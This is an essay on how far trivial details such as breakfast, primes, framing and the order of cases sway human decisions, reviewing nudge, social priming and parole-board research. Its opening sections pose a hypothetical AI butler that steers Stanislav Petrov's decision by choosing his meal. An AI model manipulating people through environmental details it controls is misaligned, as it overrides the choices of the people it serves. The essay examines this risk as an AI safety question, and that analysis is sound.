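# How much leverage trivial environmental details give an AI over human decisions

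## What does it mean for a trivial detail to sway a decision?

Small features of a person's surroundings, such as the food on the table or the order of names on a form, may affect a decision even when they are irrelevant to it. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have long argued about how strong these effects are. The question also matters for AI safety, because an AI that managed someone's home or what appears on their screen would control many such features at once.

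Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in that field, illustrates the worry concisely in *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, an essay based on an idea developed with Rebecca Gorman. It starts from a real event. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning base, saw satellite warnings of five missiles heading for the Soviet Union. He had been told to report such warnings, which could easily have led to nuclear war, but he did not. Armstrong adds an invented detail: Petrov had porridge that morning, and if he had eaten eggs he would have decided differently. The story has one version in which somebody merely knows this and another in which somebody served the porridge on purpose to settle the decision.

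Armstrong points out that an AI butler in charge of Petrov's breakfast could not avoid influencing his decision, since it would have to serve something, and sending him to work hungry would also have consequences. If the butler knows which decision each breakfast leads to, choosing the breakfast also means choosing the decision, unless its designers can make it ignore that influence when it chooses, as Armstrong proposes. But the fact that some influence is unavoidable does not excuse every use of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) makes a comparison to a packed subway car, where a passenger cannot help bumping into people but is still not entitled to bump a rival for a job out through the closing doors.

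The story requires that breakfast affect the decision, that the AI know which breakfast leads to which decision, and that it be able to arrange the meal. A butler can arrange a meal. Armstrong stipulates that breakfast matters and that the AI knows how, because the essay is about what people should want from an AI with such knowledge. Whether any AI could have that knowledge is an empirical question.

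### Reasons and incidental factors

Petrov's own explanation of that night does not mention food. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he said the alert looked suspiciously strong because it had passed 28 or 29 security checks, and he was not sure that was possible. Radar operators had also told him that they registered no missiles. His main reason, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that a real American attack would have come as a barrage, not as five missiles. He still put the odds at 50-50. He was the only one on the team with a civilian education, and he believed that any of his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm.

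The silent radar and the small number of missiles are reason-giving factors, features of a situation that a person could count for or against an option. Cost, effort, danger, hurry and another person's request are too, even when they are minor. The porridge is an incidental factor, which gives no reason to decide either way.

The philosopher John Doris offers a usable test for telling them apart. In *Précis of Talking to Our Selves* (2018), he argues that a person would refuse to cite some causes of her behaviour in defence of what she did, even if she knew that they had moved her. His example is ballot order. Candidates at the top of a ballot may gain several percentage points, yet one does not hear voters say that they chose a candidate because she came first. Temptation is different. Doris describes eating a salt-caramel donut that he knows he will regret, and its taste is an intelligible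 reason for eating it, though a poor one.

The same detail can be relevant to one decision and trivial to another. Rain is a good reason to postpone a picnic but not to refuse someone a loan. Much of the evidence often cited for the power of trivial details concerns effort or social pressure, and an experiment showing that people respond to effort is weak evidence that they respond to details irrelevant to the decision.

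Researchers use several terms for ways of influencing a choice, and these do not match the distinction exactly. Priming means exposing people to a cue that is supposed to change their later behaviour by activating a related idea, without their noticing the influence. Any effect it has comes through incidental factors. The popular image of priming is a subliminal message urging people to drink Coke, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the effectiveness of this technique "almost certainly wildly exaggerated".

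Framing means describing the same option in different words. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die. Both statements give the same information, but a patient might take the surgeon's wording as a hint about what the surgeon recommends, which would make the wording a kind of reason for the patient's choice.

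Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use "nudge" to mean a change in how options are presented that doesn't forbid any of them or change incentives much. For example, a cafeteria manager nudges customers by putting the healthier dishes at eye level. Defaults are one kind of nudge, and a frame can be another. A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing, as when an employer enrols new staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. But a default saves people effort, and staff may read it as advice, so if they stay in the plan, that doesn't show that they were swayed by something they had no reason to care about.

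### Sensitive decisions and steerable ones

Suppose that eggs really would have changed Petrov's mind. It would still not follow that anybody could have used eggs to change it.

In an example from the philosopher James Woodward's *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006), Billy has promised to throw a rock at a bottle if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws, and the bottle shatters. The scratch made the difference, but only because of the promise. Woodward calls a causal claim sensitive when it holds in the actual circumstances but would fail if those circumstances were changed in various ways. He takes the idea from David Lewis, who used the example of a letter of recommendation. The letter gets one candidate a job, so the runner-up goes elsewhere and displaces somebody else, and eventually people marry and have children who would otherwise never have existed.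 Those children eventually die, so their deaths depend on the letter. Someone who shoots a victim at point-blank range can count on the result, but nobody could write a reference in order to bring about a particular death eighty years later.

If Petrov's breakfast mattered, it probably mattered in the way the letter did, or in the way a butterfly's wingbeat is said to matter to next month's weather. To steer a decision with such a detail, a person must also be able to predict which way it will push the decision.

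In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony draw a related distinction between bias, the average error in a set of judgments, and noise, the scatter of those errors. A detail can add scatter without moving the average. Suppose that swapping porridge for eggs would reverse the decisions of 10 officers out of 100. If five of them switch from silence to reporting and five switch the other way, the swap has changed ten decisions, but the share of officers who report stays the same. If all ten switch to reporting, that share rises by ten percentage points.

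A butler that could predict which officers switch in which direction could also exploit the first situation, by serving each man the breakfast that produced the decision it wanted. Woodward allows for this, remarking that a being with complete knowledge of the laws of nature and the state of the universe would have little use for the notion of sensitivity. Much less knowledge can be enough, since anyone who has heard of Billy's promise can break the bottle by tickling Suzy's nose. Sensitivity therefore limits what a person with ordinary knowledge can do with a detail, and how far it limits an AI depends on what the AI can find out.

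It is hard to find out whether a trivial detail swayed a particular decision because the decision happens only once, a difficulty that has little to do with intelligence. Kahneman told an interviewer in The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* that "we cannot identify noise in a particular judgement" and must look at sets of judgments instead. Petrov faced that alarm once, and nobody could rerun the night with a different meal to see whether his decision changed. Doris similarly notes that group figures imply ballot order tipped some voters but do not reveal which ones.

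### Measuring leverage

Leverage is how far someone who controls a detail can change the probability of a chosen decision, in a direction picked in advance. If D is the decision that the controller wants, then

leverage = P(D, if the controller arranges the detail) − P(D, if the detail is left to chance).

The natural measure of a detail's sway is the percentage-point change in the share of people who choose D. Interpreting that change requires a baseline. *Translating the Statistical Representation of the Effects of Education Interventions*, a guide for researchers, gives the example of a programme that lowers the share of pupils suspended from school by three percentage points. This removes more than half of the cases if 5% of pupils would otherwise be suspended, but it is a modest change if 40% would be.

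Many psychological outcomes are scores rather than yes-or-no choices, so researchers often report an effect size called d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. Others report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. By statistician Jacob Cohen's convention, an r of about 0.10 is small, 0.30 moderate and 0.50 large.

We can turn d into a share of people by assuming that scores in the untreated (control) group follow a bell curve and that the treatment shifts the whole curve upward by d standard deviations. The share of treated people who score above the control group's median is then Φ(d), the area under a standard bell curve to the left of d. The same body of studies has produced two estimates of the average effect of nudges, d = 0.43 and d = 0.04. At 0.43, about 67% of treated people exceed the control median, and at 0.04, about 52% do. Without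 the treatment, 50% would have exceeded it, so the treatment moved about 17 people in 100 above the median on the larger estimate and about 2 in 100 on the smaller.

The midpoint is also where a push shows up most. Suppose that people choose an option whenever their inclination toward it passes some threshold. The same shift in inclination then produces very different changes in behaviour, depending on how many would have chosen the option without it:

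| Share who would choose the option anyway | Share at d = 0.43 | Share at d = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 52% |
| 25% | 40% | 26% |
| 5% | 11% | 5.4% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.1% |

An influence that looks respectable among undecided people does little, in absolute terms, to produce a decision that hardly anyone was going to make.

For two groups of equal size, a d of 0.04 corresponds to an r of about 0.02. Doris quotes the same r for the link between regular aspirin and a lower risk of heart attack, and uses it to argue that tiny effects can matter. They can matter across a large population, since a doctor who recommends aspirin to thousands of patients will prevent some heart attacks. But an influence that small is of little use to someone who needs a particular officer to make a particular decision.

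### Why published effects run high

Both estimates for nudges appear in Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. The higher one is the plain average of the published results. The lower one, with a range of 0.00 to 0.14, is what remained after a statistical correction for publication bias, the tendency of positive results to reach print more often than null ones. (A variant of the analysis that kept only the most precise result from each study gave 0.11.)

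The bias distorts results most when studies are small. With 50 people in each group, a result has to reach roughly d = 0.39 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.04 and journals publish only significant positive findings, every published study will overstate the effect about tenfold, even if all the researchers are honest. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos. Nudges in academic journals raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points in 126 trials by two "nudge units", teams that test nudges in public services. DellaVigna and Linos had the complete record of the nudge units' trials, which covered 23 million people, so no unflattering results were left out.

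An average can also hide heterogeneity, which is real variation in an effect between interventions, people or settings. Maier and colleagues found signs of it in nearly every area they examined, and accept that some nudges may work even if the average effect is close to zero. Part of the variation comes from averaging different kinds of nudge together. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports an average d of 0.58 for defaults, which it classes as acting on effort, and 0.31 for priming, though from few studies of each kind. Even the average of 0.43 is therefore a poor guide to how much porridge can affect a decision. Susceptibility also varies between people in a way that matters for steering. According to the review in *Emotion Beyond Bias*, it depends on whether the person already wanted the option.

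Researchers usually check a surprising result with a close replication, which repeats the study and follows the original method as exactly as possible. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* reports that, from the early 2010s, a surprisingly large number of social-science experiments failed this check. A failure may mean that the first result was a fluke. Defenders of the original sometimes reply that the effect is real but depends on conditions nobody recorded. Even if they are right, someone trying to steer people can't rely on an effect that disappears when careful researchers try to reproduce it.

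HealthDay's *Could Your Breakfast Cloud Your Judgment* (2017) describes how Soyoung Park's team at the University of Lübeck tested whether breakfast affects decisions. The team had 87 students play the ultimatum game, in which a player can accept an unfair share of some money or reject it and leave both players with nothing. Among students who had eaten a high-carbohydrate breakfast, 53% rejected unfair offers, compared with 24% of those who had eaten a low-carbohydrate one. But the students had chosen their own breakfasts, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The team then served 24 men both kinds of breakfast on different days and again saw more rejections after the high-carbohydrate meal, although the two meals also differed in fat.

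The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Is the effect they found too large to believe?* (2019), did not expect the 29-point gap to survive a replication, and wanted someone to repeat the study from scratch. Even if the finding is right, it concerns how readily people punish a stingy partner in a game, and Armstrong's butler could not use it to predict which breakfast would make Petrov pick up the telephone.

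## Do unnoticed words and images change what people do?

From the 1990s on, social psychologists published hundreds of results suggesting that incidental words and images change what people do next. Researchers call this social priming. For example, a reminder of money seemed to make people less helpful, and a reminder of God seemed to make them more generous. If the early results were right, an AI that controls a screen could easily influence people by changing a word or an image, and hardly anyone would notice.

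### From a word to an action

Social priming builds on an older and much better established finding, semantic priming. According to the spreading-activation model of memory, the mind links related concepts, and activating one partly activates those linked to it. *On the psychology of environmental preferences* describes the usual test, in which participants judge as fast as they can whether a string of letters is a word. They recognise "nurse" sooner after "doctor" than after "airplane". This effect is on how quickly people process a related word, and it does not show whether the word changes their behaviour.

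In *Automaticity of Social Behavior*, Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996) argued that people hold behaviours in memory much as they hold concepts and attitudes, so a cue should be able to activate a behaviour too. William James had claimed in 1890 that imagining a movement awakens it to some degree. Research on imitation also suggested that people use the same mental representations to perceive an action and to perform it.

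On this theory, a student who reads "grey" and "Florida" in a language exercise starts thinking of old people without meaning to. That idea activates the idea of slowness, which activates the behaviour of moving slowly, so she walks down the corridor a little more slowly than she otherwise would. She doesn't correct for the influence because she is unaware of it.

The case for priming weakens with each step from reading a word to acting differently. In *Behavioral Priming*, Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) cited neuroscience research suggesting that even semantic priming needs a fairly salient word and some attention to it. They doubted that a few words about old age, scattered through an exercise on something else, could change how a person walks. Evidence from word recognition supports the early steps, in which a word brings related ideas to mind, but doesn't settle whether behavior changes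 as a result.

### The walking study

Bargh and his co-authors tested the last link directly. Students unscrambled sentences, which for some students contained words related to old age, and then walked down a hallway while someone timed them with a stopwatch. The team ran the experiment twice, with 30 students each time. Those who had seen the old-age words walked more slowly, and the effects were large for so few words (d = 1.04 and d = 0.79). On the conversion used earlier, the larger figure means that about 85% of them took longer than the typical student in the control group.

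Doyen and colleagues repeated the study in Brussels with 120 students. They replaced the stopwatch with hidden infrared sensors and kept the experimenters from knowing who had received which sentences. Students who had read the old-age words took 6.27 seconds to cover the distance and the others took 6.39, a difference well within chance and opposite to the original effect.

A second experiment tested whether the experimenters could have produced the original result. Ten new experimenters tested 50 students, and this time they knew who had read the old-age words. Half of the experimenters had been led to believe that these students would walk more slowly, and half that they would walk faster. When the experimenters expected slower walking, the sensors recorded 6.95 seconds for students who had read the old-age words and 6.52 for the rest. When they expected faster walking, the sensors recorded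 no real difference, but the experimenters' stopwatches showed the students who had read the old-age words walking faster.

Doyen and colleagues concluded that the words and the experimenters' expectations both mattered, because expectation alone had not made students who read the old-age words walk faster than the others. With about 25 students in each group, this is weak evidence that the words had an effect. The experimenters' influence was clearer, since students walked about 0.7 seconds faster for experimenters who expected fast walking, whichever sentences they had read. They presumably picked up on something in the experimenter's manner.

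The students also had some awareness of what the words were about. Only four of those who read them in the first experiment mentioned old age unprompted, but when asked to choose among four pictures of social groups, they picked the old person more often than chance would predict. Almost none of them noticed any connection between the words and their walking.

Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* recounts Bargh's objections to the replication. He said that his own experimenter did not know which students had which words. He also suggested that Belgians might not associate age with slowness, and that Doyen's team had used so many old-age words that students noticed the theme, which could cancel an unconscious effect. The team had surveyed 80 people to find words that French-speaking Belgians connect with old age. It later ran another replication designed to meet his objections, which also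 failed.

Bargh's strongest argument was that many other studies had already confirmed the effect. In 2026, Replication Index, a blog that audits psychological research, reviewed those studies and found much weaker evidence. In 1998 Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues had twice compared old-age words with neutral ones and found d = 0.25 and d = 0.29, neither statistically significant. Their paper focused instead on a different result, that participants who had also been asked about the Dutch Queen Mother walked faster. Another team found priming only in self-conscious people. A third found no overall effect (d = −0.05), only one that depended on the rule participants followed for when to stop working on anagrams. Each paper was presented as a discovery about when priming works, although none had reproduced the basic difference between old-age and neutral words. The first clear success, with d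 = 0.70, came in 2011.

Replication Index pooled the 15 tests available by 2012, corrected for publication bias, and estimated an effect of d = 0.42, with a range from −0.01 to 0.71. Even if 0.42 were right, a study of 30 people would have only about a 20% chance of reaching significance, so Bargh had about a 4% chance of succeeding twice in a row.

Daniel Kahneman, who had featured priming prominently in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, proposed in 2012 that Bargh and other leading researchers settle the matter by running their own rigorous replications. They never ran these studies, which with 400 participants would have had about a 98% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.40. Bargh told a journalist that he did not want to assign graduate students to such stigmatized research, and that he doubted anyone would believe him if it succeeded.

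### What happened when other laboratories tried

One failed replication could be bad luck, so *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) examined 70 close replications of 49 findings from across the field. The replications averaged 434 participants, compared with 63 in the originals. The effect was smaller in the replication than in the original in 94% of cases, and only 12 of the 70 replications (17%) found a significant effect in the original direction.

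All 12 successful replications came from the 18 teams that included at least one author of the original study. Those teams found an average effect of d = 0.40. The other 52 replications came from independent teams. None of them succeeded, and their average effect was d = 0.002, with a range from −0.03 to 0.03. Even if none of the effects were real, chance alone should have given the independent teams about one significant result in the right direction.

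Those 52 results varied no more than random sampling can explain. If some primes worked in some places, the results should have varied more, so their spread is as discouraging as their average for anybody hoping to steer people with primes. A prime could still push some people one way and others the opposite way, like the officers in the porridge example, but these pushes would have to cancel out in nearly every study.

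Mac Giolla and colleagues concede that their sample was not random. Sceptics may have picked the findings that looked most fragile, and the independent teams tested only 35 of the 49. Still, these findings include some of the best known in the field.

*Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reaches a much more favourable conclusion. This meta-analysis statistically pools 351 studies and finds an average effect of d = 0.37 on behaviour. The effect was about the same for words that name an action, such as "go", and words that merely suggest one, such as "church", and it remained after several corrections for publication bias. An earlier meta-analysis by Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, *On Priming Action*, found a similar figure from 352 effects.

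| Evidence | Average d | Share of primed people above the control group's median |
|---|---|---|
| All studies pooled by Dai and colleagues | 0.37 | 64% |
| Replications involving an original author | 0.40 | 66% |
| Preregistered studies within Dai and colleagues' pool | 0.02 | 51% |
| Independent replications | 0.002 | 50.1% |

The two methods disagree mainly because they use different evidence. A meta-analysis averages the studies that researchers chose to run, write up and share. Bias corrections try to estimate how many disappointing results are missing from the pattern of available ones, then adjust the average. But they work poorly when researchers have turned disappointing results into significant ones, for instance by trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked, because those studies remain in the record as apparent successes. Mac Giolla and colleagues note that the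 accuracy of a correction depends on how common such practices were, which nobody knows.

Preregistration removes much of this freedom because researchers commit to a hypothesis and an analysis before they collect the data. Replication Index reports that the preregistered studies in Dai and colleagues' collection averaged d = 0.02. Dai and colleagues also summarise a meta-analysis of money priming in which both published and unpublished studies showed an effect but preregistered ones did not. Because the preregistered studies agree with the independent replications, the larger overall average is better explained by how researchers produced the other studies. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) challenges defenders to show the effect in the laboratory if it is robust.

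### Did the replications miss something?

Defenders of priming have two main replies. One is that the effects depend on context, such as the country or decade of the study. Jay Van Bavel and colleagues tested this idea on the Reproducibility Project, which had repeated 100 psychology studies. They had raters judge how much each study's result was likely to depend on factors such as the place or the participants' race. Medical Xpress' *When it comes to replicating studies, context matters* (2016) reports that studies rated as more dependent on context replicated less often, as did studies whose original authors had not endorsed the replication plan.

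The correlation between context ratings and replication was modest (r = −0.23), and context may not explain it. In *The association between “contextual dependence” and replicability in psychology may be spurious*, Inbar separated the social and personality studies from the cognitive ones. The social and personality studies had higher context ratings and replicated 28% of the time, compared with 53% for the cognitive studies. Within each group, the correlation was close to zero (r = −0.08 and −0.04). Inbar compares this to bearded people being taller on average than beardless people because most of them are men. Cognitive studies may still replicate better because they depend less on context, but the two fields also differ in their methods, and we can't tell from these data which difference matters.

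Context could explain some of the 52 failures. But to explain all of them, it must have ruined every attempt by more than 160 researchers who followed the original methods as closely as they could. An effect that fragile would also be of little use for influencing people.

The other reply is that participants in large replications don't pay enough attention. Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023), in *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology*, reviewed projects in which many laboratories ran the same experiment. They are sympathetic to priming, but they count only one success in 17 such attempts, and they doubt that one. It came from the Many Labs projects, which put participants through a rapid series of short experiments. Participants expected people to save less water when those people were called "consumers" rather than "individuals". But "consume" is close to the opposite of "conserve",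 so the participants may have taken the word as information about those people. Two other priming experiments in the Many Labs projects failed.

Baumeister and his co-authors found that the projects often had to discard 20–40% of their participants, many of them for careless answers. In quite a few projects, checks showed that the manipulation had not worked. If a film meant to make people sad leaves them cheerful, the experiment can't test what sadness does. Projects that involved live contact between people did better than those in which participants sat alone at a computer.

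This criticism is fair for some replications, but it fits priming badly. Doyen's experimenters kept to a script but stayed in the room with each student throughout, and the words still had no effect. Baumeister and colleagues themselves find priming's poor results in the Many Labs format surprising, because quick cognitive tasks generally replicated well there.

They also suspect that journals prefer failed replications to successful ones. That preference might hide some successes, but it would not reduce the average effect to zero. If the true effect were d = 0.40 and journals published only the non-significant replications, studies with 126 participants, the median size in Mac Giolla and colleagues' review, would still show an average effect of roughly 0.2.

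Taken together, the defences of priming suggest that it would be very hard to use. Bargh worried that participants who noticed the theme of the words would stop responding to them, and Baumeister and his colleagues worry that participants who pay too little attention won't respond at all. A controller would have to get a person to pay enough attention to respond to the words, but not enough to notice their theme. The person would also have to care already about the goal that the words bring to mind, since Weingarten and colleagues found stronger effects for goals that people valued. Priming might then strengthen a wish the person already had, but it would be a poor way to get them to do something they had no wish to do.

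### Moods, rooms and moral judgments

Besides testing words, researchers have changed the smell of a room, put people in a bad mood or shown them pictures, and then asked for their opinions. Knobe (2021) reviews many of these experiments in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*. A faint image of $100 bills did not increase people's support for capitalism when researchers repeated the study, and a picture of Rodin's *The Thinker* did not make them more inclined towards atheism.

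Disgust has been tested most thoroughly. Early studies suggested that a foul smell or a bitter drink makes people condemn others more harshly. In one, participants watched a repulsive film scene, and those who then washed their hands gave different moral judgments from those who did not (d = −0.85), but a replication found d = 0.01. A meta-analysis of 51 disgust studies with 5,102 participants found a small average effect of 0.11, which fell to −0.01 after correction for publication bias. A study of 57 people found that a bitter drink had a very large effect (d = 1.22), but a replication by another team with 1,137 people found a negligible effect in the opposite direction.

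These results also help answer the objection that the manipulations failed. In many of the disgust studies, checks confirmed that participants felt disgusted, yet they judged much as everyone else did. Distraction had a similar result in another experiment, in which people considered moral dilemmas while watching a stream of digits and pressing a button whenever a 5 appeared. The extra task slowed some of their answers but didn't change their decisions.

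Knobe had expected the opposite and admits that he cannot explain this stability. He does report one situational effect that holds up. People are more likely to object to diverting a runaway train from five people to one if they have just considered pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. Considering the diversion first has much less effect on their view of the footbridge case. The footbridge case probably draws their attention to the person who dies, and they then notice that someone also dies in the diversion case. If so, the order matters because the first case makes them notice something relevant to the decision, which a smell or a bitter drink does not do. Framing effects also depend on the content of a question, and they too have replicated far better than priming effects, which is why *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (Knobe 2025) treats them separately.

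This evidence bears only indirectly on someone like Petrov, because judgments about imaginary trains have no consequences. It also covers only short exposures. Knobe suggests in *Brief Changes to the Situation Don’t Have Much Impact on Judgments* (2024) that a person's emotions over twenty years may well shape her views, even though a day of different emotions would not. An AI that ran a home would have years to influence the people in it, and five-minute experiments neither rule out nor support such a slow effect.

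### Cues that people cannot see

Most of the words in these experiments were in plain view. Subliminal cues, which appear too briefly or faintly for people to notice, worry the public most. They can affect how people process words. Dai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Van den Bussche and colleagues that found a large average effect (d = 0.80) across 88 results, but those results concern semantic priming, such as recognising "dog" more easily after a hidden "cat".

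The evidence that hidden cues change behaviour is much weaker. In their 1996 paper, Bargh and colleagues reported that participants shown subliminal images of Black men's faces reacted with more hostility to an annoying request from the experimenter. They also cited a 1983 study in which people gave longer electric shocks to a stranger after subliminal exposure to words about hostility. These findings rest on the same theory as the walking study and come from the same period of small experiments that were not preregistered. Mac Giolla and colleagues included "nonconscious" among their review's search terms and found no successful independent replication of any kind.

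Replication Index notes that many of the more modest subliminal effects are also hard to replicate, and that participants in some studies may have glimpsed images the researchers thought were hidden. A hidden word can probably make a related word easier to read a moment later, but no independent replication has yet shown that it can make a person do something they would not otherwise have done.

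## Do hunger, weather and sports results sway judges and voters?

Judges and voters make important decisions, which participants in priming experiments rarely do, and courts and election offices keep records of them. Researchers have searched these records for signs that meals, heat, football scores and shark attacks affected the decisions. Unlike experimenters, these researchers can't control who is exposed to what, which causes most of the disputes about their results.

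### The parole boards

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) tested the old joke that justice is what the judge ate for breakfast. It covers 1,112 rulings that eight experienced Israeli judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges sat on two parole boards, which together handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. Most prisoners wanted parole, and the rest wanted a change in their terms, such as removing a tracking device. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each. A late-morning snack and a lunch break split the day into three sessions.

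Judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session, almost never by the end, and about 65% of the time again after the break. The pattern held when the team controlled for the severity of the crime, previous imprisonments, months served and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme to go to. All eight judges were more favourable early in a session than late. The people involved seem to have been unaware of this. Of 16 board members who answered a survey, 15 thought the order of cases made no difference, and the other thought prisoners did better later in a session.

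Danziger and his co-authors suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then fall back on the easiest answer, leaving the prisoner where he is. Refusing did take less work. Unfavourable rulings took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable ones, and their written verdicts were about half as long. But the team measured neither hunger nor tiredness, and could not tell whether food, rest or a better mood made favourable rulings more common again.

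Others were less careful. Daniel Kahneman, who had edited the paper for the journal, wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that "tired and hungry judges tend to fall back on the easier default position". By October 2021 the study had more than 1,400 citations, according to a legal scholar's review, *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022). Supporters of algorithmic tools in the courts often cite the study to show how arbitrary human judges are.

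A prisoner's place in the queue is an incidental factor by Doris's test, since no judge would defend a refusal by saying that the prisoner came eleventh. If it really could move the chance of release by 65 percentage points, it would have more leverage than almost anything else in this literature. But that figure is partly a product of how the team drew the graph. Sessions varied in length, so the last points on the curve come from the few sessions that ran long. In the paper's supplement, the drop is about 45 percentage points when only the first 80% of cases in each session are included.

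### Is the effect too large?

Several critics thought the effect was implausibly large before they had another explanation for it. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, calculated that a fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to an effect size of d = 1.96. Laboratory studies of mental depletion, the kind of tiredness Danziger's team had in mind, find much smaller effects. When 23 laboratories repeated one such experiment with 2,142 participants, the effect was d = 0.04. Glöckner allows that a morning of parole hearings may tire people more than a laboratory task does, but the difference between the two effects is very large.

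The psychologist Daniel Lakens (2017) pointed out that effects of about d = 2 do occur in psychology, but they tend to be nearly tautological, such as the finding that reliable ratings are reliable. He argued that if hunger affected the mind this strongly, society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45, or would long ago have organised itself around the problem.

This is a good reason to look for another cause, but it does not identify one. Tiredness could still have a smaller effect that is mixed up with something else.

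### Who came last

The parole study can show an effect of order only if early and late cases were alike. In a reply published the same year, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard argued that the cases differed. The two had interviewed people who worked on the boards and learned that a board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break. Among the cases from each prison, prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. These prisoners made up about a third of all cases and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with a lawyer. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their strongest case first.

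At those success rates, even if every early prisoner had a lawyer and no late one did, the share of favourable rulings would fall only from 35% to 15%. That 20-point drop would be a large artefact, but lawyers could not explain a drop of 45 or 65 points unless they also put their stronger cases first.

Danziger's team replied that the effect of order remained when they controlled for legal representation. Chatziathanasiou finds the reply inconclusive because the team did not report how much smaller the effect became. The team also argued that the prison of origin didn't matter, but had data to support this for only five of the 50 days.

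Accounts also differ on what determined the order. The original paper says that it depended, with rare exceptions, on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, but that can't fully explain the order if many prisoners had no lawyer. A later paper from the same group reports that, according to officials, the prison service set the order at random, and that late vans and lawyers sometimes disrupted it.

### A judge who watches the clock

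Glöckner's own objection applies even if the cases arrive in random order. He simulated a judge who never gets tired and decides every case on its merits, but who avoids starting a long case just before a break.

The simulation begins with 10,000 cases in random order, of which the judge will grant 36%, as in the real data. In one version, refusals take 5.21 minutes on average and favourable rulings 7.37, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes for both. The judge works through the list until the next case would push the session past an hour, then takes a break and starts the new session with that case.

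Suppose that five minutes remain. Only 12% of the cases that the judge would grant are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of those the judge would refuse. Applied to 1,000 randomly chosen next cases, Glöckner's percentages work out as follows:

| With five minutes left | Would be granted | Would be refused | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 cases | 360 | 640 | 36% |
| Cases heard before the break | 43 | 294 | 13% |
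| Cases held over until after it | 317 | 346 | 48% |

The rulings just before the break are therefore mostly refusals, and the first ruling after it is unusually likely to be favourable. With 15 minutes left, almost any case fits before the break, so the share of favourable rulings stays close to 36%. Sessions contain different numbers of cases, so the effect is spread over many places in the queue and the curve slopes gradually. The simulated curve starts at about 45% and falls towards zero, although no prisoner's outcome depends on his place in the queue.

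The judge in this simulation only has to guess roughly how long the case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file, and does not have to foresee the ruling. Danziger's team had said that judges knew nothing about the next case, so Glöckner also simulated a judge who stops once a case has run past the limit, and the slope disappeared. It returned, with a fall of about 15 points, when he made successive rulings weakly correlated and dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger's team had done for its graph. Favourable rulings take longer and are more likely to run past the limit, so dropping the final cases removes a disproportionate number of them.

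Glöckner estimates that time management could account for a fall of 15 to 45 percentage points, depending on how much judges could guess about the next case, but he does not claim that it explains everything. His simulated sessions begin with 45% favourable rulings, compared with 65% in the real ones. The high share of favourable rulings first thing in the morning is especially hard to explain this way, since a board is unlikely to hold a case over from the previous day.

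### New rulings from the same courts

Two of the original researchers have since studied parole rulings again. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 rulings from 82 days in 2005, 2006 and 2008, newly collected from the case files. The share of prisoners released fell from about 60% at the start of a session to about 30% late in it. After controls, each additional place in the queue lowered the chance of parole by 1.38 percentage points, so ten places lowered it by about 14 points, with a range of roughly 8 to 20.

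The new data partly support Weinshall-Margel and Shapard. Prisoners who appeared later were less likely to have a lawyer, and this was the only one of 12 characteristics that differed clearly with order. But the difference is too small to produce the pattern. The first three prisoners in a session were 17 percentage points more likely than the rest to have a lawyer, and prisoners with lawyers were 18 points more likely to get parole, so lawyers explain a gap of only about 3 points. The team also found the effect of order when it looked separately at prisoners with and without lawyers.

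Glöckner's explanation fits the data less well. If judges postpone long cases until after a break, early cases in a session should be longer than late ones, but Meier and colleagues found no such difference. The effect shrank when they left out the first three or the last three cases of each session, but it remained substantial.

One result in the same paper gives some reason for caution. The paper mainly studies whether early release makes prisoners more or less likely to return to prison, and it treats the order of cases as random. By this method, early release lowers a borderline prisoner's chance of returning by 64 percentage points, with a range from about 13 to an impossible 115, though only 42% of all the prisoners returned. A simpler comparison, which controls for the facts in the case files, gives 12 points. Early release may help borderline prisoners unusually much, or the estimate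 may be imprecise. The same pattern would also appear if the prisoners who came late were worse risks in ways not recorded in the files, which would have given judges good reasons to refuse more of them. Meier and colleagues calculate that such hidden differences would have to be more than three times as strong as the recorded ones to explain away the effect on parole.

Chatziathanasiou concluded in 2022 that there is no hungry-judge effect. That seems right for the original fall of 65 points, but the newer rulings make it hard to say that the order of cases had no influence. A reasonable estimate is that order could still account for a fall of 10 to 15 points over ten cases, and hidden differences between prisoners might reduce that further.

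### Hunger or something else?

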